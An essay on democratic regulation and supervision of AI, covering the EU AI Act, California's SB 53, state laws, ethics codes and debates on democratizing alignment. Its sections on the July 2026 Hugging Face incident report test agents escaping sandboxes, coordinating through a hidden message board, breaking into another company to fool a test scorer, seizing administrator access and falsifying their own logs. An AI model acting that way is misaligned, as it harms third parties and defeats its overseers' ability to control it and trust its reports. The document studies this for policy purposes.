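# Democratic Regulation and Supervision as a Check on AI

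## What democratic supervision of AI is and what its defenders claim

Democratic supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) is the control of AI by elected legislatures and the public authorities that answer to them. Legislatures pass laws on how companies may develop, release and use AI. The authorities check whether companies obey, and penalise those that don't. Societies already govern medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations this way, and many people expect the same method to keep AI manageable. That expectation combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

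Regulation means binding rules, under public authority, about how companies develop, release or use a technology, such as a law that every car must have working brakes. Supervision is the continuing work of a public authority that checks whether people keep the rules, by gathering information, inspecting and ordering changes. For example, an inspector may test a car's brakes every year and have the power to take it off the road.

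People tend to confuse two meanings of human control. People have operational control when they can direct, correct and stop a given system, as a driver can with a car. A society has collective control when it decides which systems get built and used, as a city does when it closes its centre to cars. Either can exist without the other. A developer's engineers might be able to halt any of their models within seconds while the public has no influence over what they build next. A parliament might also pass strict laws about systems that the engineers who built them cannot reliably stop.

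A few more terms recur in the laws. A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model, puts it to use. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time, and legislators often identify them by the computing power used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations.

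### The chain of premises

The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is one scholarly defence of democratic supervision. It concedes that democracies respond to crises late and confusedly, and muddle through even when they prevail. Much of its case for persisting is that if nobody works out how public regulation would function in practice, companies will govern themselves through private bodies such as the board Facebook set up to rule on its own content decisions. It concludes that careful regulation of AI systems is "possible and often desirable". Its two case studies are social media moderation and wearable medical devices, so it gives only limited support to the much stronger claim that the same regulatory methods will work for agents that can break into computers.

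Spelled out, the stronger claim is a chain of six premises:

1. Legislators can write shared moral judgements as law. Most people agree that a company shouldn't endanger strangers for the sake of an experiment, but a court needs that in words it can apply.
2. The law covers the dangerous conduct. A statute about products on sale misses a model that never leaves the developer's own computers.
3. Supervisors can see that conduct, early enough to do something about it.
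4. Sanctions change it. Breaking the rule has to cost the company more than it gains.
5. People, or rules built into the AI systems, then keep those systems in check. An obedient company still has to be able to stop its own agents.
6. The rules survive pressure from developers who want them weaker and from rival states that don't have them.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true. A well-drafted law does nothing about conduct that inspectors never learn of, and a heavy fine does little for safety if the company is willing to control its models but doesn't know how. If, for illustration, the premises are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent.

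Assuming the premises are independent is probably too harsh, since a government that resists lobbying is also more likely to pay for good inspectors. The premises can also be partly true. An authority that sees half of the dangerous conduct may still deter some of the rest. These figures are therefore not a forecast, but someone who finds each step plausible may still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion.

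AI systems also influence what citizens read and come to want. If that influence is strong enough, the preferences that legislators are supposed to turn into law are partly a product of the systems being regulated. The Knight Institute essay treats this circularity as a separate kind of obstacle from weak institutions or lobbying.

Defenders and critics can accept all six premises and still misunderstand each other, because "manageable" can mean two things. It can mean that harm is rare and repairable, which is the standard for cars and aircraft. When people die, investigators find out why and legislators tighten the rules. It can also mean that no irreversible harm happens at all. Learning from accidents works well when harm is repairable, but it doesn't help with an accident that nobody recovers from.

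SB 53 is closer to the repairable standard. Its findings list loss of control as a danger of advanced AI, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. But its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That would be terrible, but a state the size of California would survive it. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it (24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a court filing against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a danger that could not be repaired. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very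 near term", against which a 15-day reporting deadline would do little.

In its findings, the California Legislature describes the aim of its statute as more transparency. It never promised that the statute would be enough, and it adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

### The main laws

A September 2026 overview on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' commentary, ranks the European Union's recently amended AI Act as the world's most comprehensive AI law. The United States has no federal equivalent. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has passed none of them. The administration prefers voluntary commitments.

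Individual states have passed their own laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York brought its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act closer to the Californian model, with the same revenue test for the largest developers. Illinois went further by also requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois.

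| Law | Date | Whom it binds | Chief duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (European Union) | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in over several years | Developers and deployers of AI in the EU market, wherever they are based | Duties rise with risk; developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models; most duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents |
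| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers active in New York, with the same $500 million line for most duties | Publish and follow a risk framework, and report safety incidents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Undergo a yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
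| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Enacted January 2025, in effect since 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, including foreign ones active in Korea | Tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and manage the risks of high-impact uses |

In California and New York, the developer writes its own safety plan and the state enforces it. The Illinois audit adds an outside auditor to this arrangement.

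### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a loss-of-control incident, meaning an AI system acted outside what its developer had authorised and nobody stopped it in time. It also involved internal use, which is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

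To find out how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on the incident that it ran the test without the safeguards that stop its public products from doing such work, so that it could measure the upper limit of the models' ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no internet access beyond an internal service for installing software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises and that some of the tasks may have no solution, which explains much of what followed.

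Agents stuck on those tasks found flaws in the software-installing service. They used the service to reach the internet and turned it into a message board where they could leave notes for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best counts. The three, who work at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' transcripts. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes around 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and most of the rest to the internal model.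 OpenAI supplied the data and limited the inquiry mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July, so the figures cover little of what the agents did before or after.

Reports of how long the attack lasted range from hours to four and a half days, and much of the difference comes from where the count begins. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July (UTC), or just under four and a half days. The agents spent much of the first two days preparing. They took over an application on another company's cloud platform to use as a base, and collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. They got inside Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, which is presumably the starting point for the "roughly two-and-a-half days" in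 California's complaint. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes, but the agents could keep trying.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both at first described the motive as stealing the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, however, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's August account is largely consistent with this and adds that OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Some of the agents also noted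 in their reasoning that the target was out of bounds, including one that wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized."

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. Meanwhile, agents were still out of control in OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation.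 OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Its later chronology only partly supports this, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI also had earlier chances to catch the activity. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the service that installs software, and OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

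If harm is tolerable when it is rare and repairable, the incident seems to meet the second condition more easily than the first. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and some credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. In the complaint that opened one of the resulting legal actions, however, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove its case, and the figure doesn't show how many of those episodes reached anyone outside the company. For someone who cares chiefly about irreversible harm, the worst fact is that hundreds of agents attacked another company for a week without OpenAI knowing.

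The public learned of the break-in on 16 July, the culprit on 21 July, and accounts on four other online services on 28 July. The full reports, which included the sighting in May, came out on 26 August. Within days of OpenAI's admission, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that SB 53, then almost seven months old, did not oblige the company to report the attack to the state.

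## Turning moral principles into legal duties

Most people would probably agree that OpenAI ought to have told the state about the attack, but even an almost universal moral judgement isn't automatically a legal duty. To make it one, somebody has to decide who has the duty, what exactly they must do and what happens if they don't.

### Ethics codes and their critics

In the late 2010s, companies, research institutes and governments mostly tried to guide AI with voluntary ethics codes. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed these codes and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The codes differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For example, one bank may consider a lending model fair if it approves men and women at the same rate, while another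 may consider it fair if it treats applicants with the same repayment record alike. Both banks could sign the same code even though these rules can conflict.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI with medicine, where broad principles do seem to guide conduct. He argued that they work there because of the institutions around them. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI companies and their employees owe that duty mainly to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, and ethics committees that apply principles to hard cases. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but computing associations can at most expel members, who can still write software.

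Mittelstadt also cites research on ethics codes, including a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. An effect appeared only where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. Little of this research concerns AI developers, but companies with so much money at stake seem unlikely to be an exception. Mittelstadt was criticising codes on their own, and he allowed that the principles could count as a success if they led to regulation that gave developers clear duties towards users.

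Some critics go further and say that some companies never meant the codes to work. They call this ethics washing, which means publishing principles to look responsible and delay legislation. Motives are hard to prove, though Mittelstadt found the charge "difficult to dismiss". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made it against the expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write AI guidelines, of which he was a member. He complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that he had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that the group had dropped the phrase under pressure from industry. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

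### Nemitz's argument for enacted law

Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, also accused the large technology companies of funding work on ethics to delay work on law. But his main argument would hold even if every company were sincere. It rests on the constitutional principle of essentiality, which requires parliament itself to legislate on any matter that concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state. AI will affect policing, education and elections, so under this principle its basic rules belong in a statute. If a company's ethics board sets them instead, citizens have no say in the rules and cannot vote out the people who made them.

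Nemitz adds that societies have treated other technologies this way. Architects have to follow building codes, and cars need official approval before they go on the road. Industry and motoring clubs fought the duty to wear seat belts, which he credits with halving traffic deaths. He is happy for companies to have ethics rules that go further than the law, as long as they don't replace it.

The argument has a gap, because courts developed the essentiality principle mainly to stop governments from deciding by decree what parliament should decide, and a company that trains a model isn't using power that parliament delegated to it. Nemitz therefore also has to claim that the largest companies hold comparable power, and he points to their wealth, their control of the platforms where people debate politics, their data on individuals and their lead in AI. This claim is persuasive for a social network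 during an election but less so for a company that sells software to factories. Nemitz was also writing as an official of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. Finally, the principle requires parliament to decide but offers little guidance on what the law should contain, so parliament can satisfy it by passing a bad law.

### One principle, from guideline to standard

The history of one European principle shows how much a principle can change as it becomes law. In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group published guidelines that derive seven requirements from four principles. The first principle is respect for human autonomy, and the first requirement is "human agency and oversight".

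The requirement held that users should be able to make informed choices about AI systems and that no system should manipulate them. The group also described three forms of oversight. A person might approve each decision, or watch a running system and step in when it goes wrong. People might also be "in command", meaning that they consider a system's wider effects on society and decide whether to use it at all. The first two are kinds of operational control, while the third comes close to collective control. The requirement applied to every AI system, but companies did not have to follow it.

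Article 14 of the AI Act turned part of this into a duty. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess asylum claims, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

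The advantage of a legal duty is that somebody is responsible for meeting it, and an authority can punish them if they don't. Some of these duties are also concrete. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. But legislators let police and border authorities skip the second confirmation where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most damage in those settings.

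The article leaves out much of the original principle. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it doesn't apply to a frontier model as such. The protection against manipulation moved into a separate, narrower ban. The idea of people in command was reduced to an overseer's power not to use the system in a particular situation. A clerk can therefore veto its use in one decision, but the public has no say over whether the office should have bought it. Researchers also disagree about whether overseers can do what the article requires in practice.

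The word "effectively" doesn't tell an engineer what to build, so the law relies on technical standards for the detail. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the Act, including on human oversight. Their joint committee has been drafting one that covers logging, transparency and oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most will presumably follow the standard because it is safer, which would make it the rule in practice.

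A standard can make the duty testable, for example by requiring a developer to measure how long an operator takes to halt the system and how often operators notice errors planted in its output. But a technical committee may then end up making important moral choices, such as how many missed errors are acceptable in a system that screens asylum seekers. Company engineers usually have more funding for months of committee work than the people on whom the system will be used. Mittelstadt warned that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the detailed rules that people derive from it, because each step involves a new moral choice that needs its own defence. Under Nemitz's essentiality principle, parliament should make at least the most important of these choices itself.

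### Bans, assessments and a treaty

Legislators can avoid some of this loss by banning a practice outright. The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, include social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated parts of life. It was among the red lines that Metzinger had wanted. The expert group removed that phrase from a voluntary document, but five years later a ban on social scoring became binding law.

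Bans are easier to understand than duties to manage risk, but what they cover depends heavily on their wording. Many people find it creepy for a machine to read their feelings. The EU AI Act bans this in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, but allows it in shops that meet other duties. Legislators were most worried about people who can't easily walk away from a boss or a teacher, so the ban only partly satisfies those who think the practice is wrong everywhere.

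The Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they start using a system. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must record whom the system will affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the authority of the results. In doing so, they can consider moral issues that no legislator foresaw. But this requirement doesn't set a level of harm above which a deployer must abandon its plan, so an organisation could describe a serious risk honestly and still go ahead, unless some other law prevented it.

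The most openly moral text is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. States that join the treaty agree to uphold human dignity and individual autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability throughout the life of an AI system. They must also try to prevent people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence, and must offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates.

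The convention is broad partly because it is vague. Each state can apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with the companies through other measures, and it need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention changes little for a frontier developer until a national parliament acts on it. Its main use is probably to give courts and legislators in different countries a shared vocabulary of rights, but most of the drafting remains to be done.

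### Hart, Fuller and the AI Act

All of this assumes that people put morality into law from outside. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958 whether law already contains some morality. Their test case was a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. After the war a West German court convicted her, although she said she had only acted under the laws of the time.

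Hart understood the court to have held that the Nazi statute was too immoral to be law. He thought this was muddled, because whether a rule is law depends on how people made it and whether officials accept it, and whether anyone should obey it is a separate question. Keeping these questions apart lets people say plainly that a rule is law but too wicked to obey. In his view, if the state wanted to punish the woman, it should have passed an openly retroactive statute and admitted that it was sacrificing one principle to another.

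Fuller replied that the Nazi regime had used secret and retroactive decrees, and that its courts had ignored even the written law when it suited them. At some point such a system stops being law, because nobody can guide their conduct by it. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he set out eight conditions that rules must at least roughly meet to guide conduct. The AI Act meets most of them fairly well.

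| Fuller's condition | How the AI Act fares |
|---|---|
| General | It applies to classes of systems and companies and names no company |
| Public | Anyone can read the Act free of charge, but standards bodies usually sell the standards that fill in its detail |
| Prospective | Legislators gave companies between six months and several years to prepare for most duties |
| Clear | The bans and the list of high-risk uses are fairly specific; "effectively" and "appropriate" are not |
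| Consistent | Testing a model for bias can require sensitive data that privacy law restricts, so legislators wrote an exception |
| Possible to obey | An early draft demanded the impossible, and legislators corrected it |
| Stable | The EU amended it within about two years of its entry into force |
| Applied as written | This depends on authorities in 27 countries and the AI Office reading the same text in the same way |

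The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", but no large dataset meets that requirement. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", which developers can comply with but inspectors will find harder to check. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on public access to technical standards. In 2024 it held that the Commission had to give two non-profit organisations access to toy safety standards, because such standards are part of EU law and citizens have an interest in knowing the law.

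Clarity is the hardest condition, and Hart and Fuller disagreed about it too. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but a judge has to choose whether it covers bicycles and toy cars. Fuller asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a memorial, and argued that a judge can't apply even a plain word without asking what the rule is for. Nemitz sees this openness as a strength. Legislators negotiating the EU's data protection law faced nearly 4,000 proposed amendments, and compromise on that scale leaves vague words. He thinks judges can adapt those words to new technology, and that demanding the precision of computer code misunderstands democracy. He is probably right about courts, but developers have to design their products years before a judge rules on what a word like "effectively" means.

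Hart later objected that Fuller's eight conditions have more to do with efficiency than with morality. A poisoner also has principles of good practice, such as choosing a poison that the victim won't vomit up. South Africa enforced apartheid largely through detailed, published statutes. A clear, stable and public law could meet the eight conditions and still allow companies to run any test they liked, however dangerous to outsiders, so the law's moral content has to come from somewhere else.

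### Whose morality

The best-known attempt to measure what people want from machines is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should kill. The researchers varied nine features, such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, and estimated how much each feature changed the chance that visitors would spare someone.

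Visitors mostly preferred to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. A group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries showed a weaker preference for the young, and a group made up largely of Latin American countries, along with France, showed a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The participants were volunteers, disproportionately young, male and educated, and they were making quick choices in something like a game, so the figures don't represent national populations. Even so, the differences make it hard to believe that developers could discover one human morality and build it into their systems.

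In 2017 a German government ethics commission rejected any choice between potential victims based on personal features such as age. Parliament wrote a similar rule into road traffic law in 2021 rather than follow the average survey answer. A survey records what people prefer before anyone has argued with them, but legislators have to give reasons to people who disagree. German legislators also had a constitution that protects the dignity of old and young alike.

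That suggests letting a democratic procedure settle the disagreement. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for preferring this to rule by experts. The instrumental reason is that experts may serve the public badly or deepen inequality, and a wider group may do better. This reason could be refuted, because experts might turn out to make better rules. The other reason does not depend on results. If a few people choose the values that everybody must live with, they impose those values on the rest, even if they choose well.

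Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend the second kind of reason. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no say in return. A search engine or a fraud-detection system does this to millions of people. As evidence that people care about having a voice, they cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods between their members. Explaining the algorithm didn't make it seem fairer to the groups, but letting them discuss and change its result did, even though 80 per cent of them changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the groups may simply have discovered that the result was already the best available.

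Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, since AI doesn't in itself need special democratic approval, and that much of what it calls for duplicates institutions democracies already have. Participation also takes time and money, which the worst-off lack, so it can favour people who are already well placed. Participants may also overlook moral problems, and he thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic.

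Part of the disagreement is about whether AI changes who holds power. Himmelreich says that an AI system always works inside an institution that already had the power, such as a welfare office. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social networks and search engines couldn't exist without their algorithms, so their power comes from the system itself. They also point to Dutch municipalities where civil servants adopted AI systems without a political decision. They reply to the objection about cost by saying that organisers can pay participants, though they concede that some people won't be able to take part and will need others to represent them. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, likewise argue that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions, while granting that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means.

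Himmelreich's complaint doesn't count against legislation, because it concerns new forms of participation on top of elected parliaments. His recommendations resemble better supervision. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes a middle position, sharing the aim of democratic legitimacy but preferring indirect oversight because direct participation could overburden citizens. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system ordered by an elected government doesn't dominate citizens, although it may still oppress a minority. The dispute matters most for bodies such as the standards committees, where unelected people make choices that parliament left open. Himmelreich's remedy would be a substantial reform of such bodies.

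Democratic procedure can settle disagreement fairly only among the people who have a vote, and this limit remains whichever side of the dispute is right. Californians elect the legislators who write the rules for OpenAI, but its models may also change the lives of Brazilians and Kenyans, who have no vote in those elections.

### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

People can agree on a law without sharing a moral theory, and the Catholic Church recently reached much the same conclusion as Nemitz from very different premises. On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that earlier letter, Leo XIII responded to the misery of industrial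 workers by arguing, among other things, that the state had a duty to protect them.

In the new letter, Pope Leo calls for strong legal frameworks and independent oversight of AI, rather than leaving it to the conscience of developers. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) quotes him as writing, "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract." He repeatedly criticises the concentration of power and data in a few private hands. A co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spoke at the letter's launch as part of the Vatican's long effort to talk with the technology industry.

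People don't need to believe in God to think that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own conduct. This matters because the Church is not a democracy, and citizens who don't accept its authority have no reason to adopt a rule just because a pope asks for it. When a Catholic, a secular lawyer and an engineer worried about AI all support the same duty for different reasons, legislators can enact it without deciding which of them is right about ethics. Such agreement will be easier to find on independent oversight than on questions such as whether AI companions harm their users spiritually.

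### When the majority is wrong

Elected parliaments have passed laws to segregate people by race and sterilise disabled people. Fuller's conditions wouldn't have ruled these laws out, and a fair vote doesn't make them right. A majority today could just as lawfully order the use of AI systems to monitor an unpopular minority. Democratic control of AI would then be working as designed, but the minority would be worse off than if nobody had built the systems.

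Democracy is usually expected to operate alongside other safeguards. Nemitz treats human rights, democracy and the rule of law as a set, in which rights limit what a parliament may enact and independent courts enforce those limits. Courts have done this against governments that used data on their own citizens. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive, adopted by elected governments and the European Parliament, that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The Dutch parliament had authorised SyRI by statute, and Dutch judges may not test such statutes against the national constitution. The court therefore relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and found that the law didn't protect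 privacy well enough, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked.

Both rulings came years after the laws they overturned. Such a delay is much less tolerable when the harm is irreversible than when a government can delete a database. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has also objected that judges disagree about rights as much as legislators do and settle their disagreements the same way, by majority vote, but with far fewer voters. Companies can also invoke rights against regulation. In 2024 a federal appeals court in the United States found that California had probably violated the free-speech rights of the social network X by requiring it to report how it defines and handles hate speech and disinformation.

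## What the laws cover and how fast they fall behind

A law can be upheld in court and still miss the conduct that people worry about most. Legislators have to define what a law covers by features that a company can recognise and an official can check, because nobody would know in advance which systems a term like "dangerous AI" covered. Laws on frontier models mostly use the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, and an event that triggers the duties, such as a release or an accident.

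### Compute, revenue and timing

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The term means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the AI Act's stricter duties but not to those in SB 53.

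The European threshold is more flexible. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also consider other criteria, such as the number of parameters, test results and the model's reach in the European market. California has no comparable procedure, but its legislature counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training a model to just below it and then improving it.

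Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated as developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, KQED reports. The objection also applies to SB 53, the less strict bill he signed a year later.

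Revenue thresholds, such as SB 53's $500 million a year, spare small companies most of the paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as OpenAI's and sell nothing for a year. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, and the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

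Legislators also have to decide when the duties begin. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means giving outsiders access to it for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Internal use brings lighter duties. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The European duties depend mainly on whether a developer has placed the model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers, although the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on deployment.

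If duties begin at release, companies have a reason to delay release. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and one of its categories is keeping an activity outside the AI Act's scope. A developer could use its best model only to improve its other products and still get much of the commercial benefit. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A law that applies only to released models would not cover the most capable systems until their release, and would never cover them if the developer kept them internal.

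### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four clauses. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much such definitions matter, because it came from inside a developer's own testing programme.

| Clause in SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or theft or alteration of them, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents took credentials and some internal data, but injured nobody |
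| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but the agents injured nobody |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

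The first three clauses apply only after serious harm has happened. The agents' conduct fits two of the descriptions in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk almost exactly, but this makes no difference without the casualties or the financial damage. At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

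He was clearly right about the first three clauses, but the fourth, which doesn't require anyone to get hurt, is harder to dismiss. The exception for safety evaluations appears only in that clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, though some press coverage suggests that the law exempts anything that happens during a safety evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The agents weren't supposed to set up a secret message board or, as the outside investigators found, falsify parts of their own activity logs.

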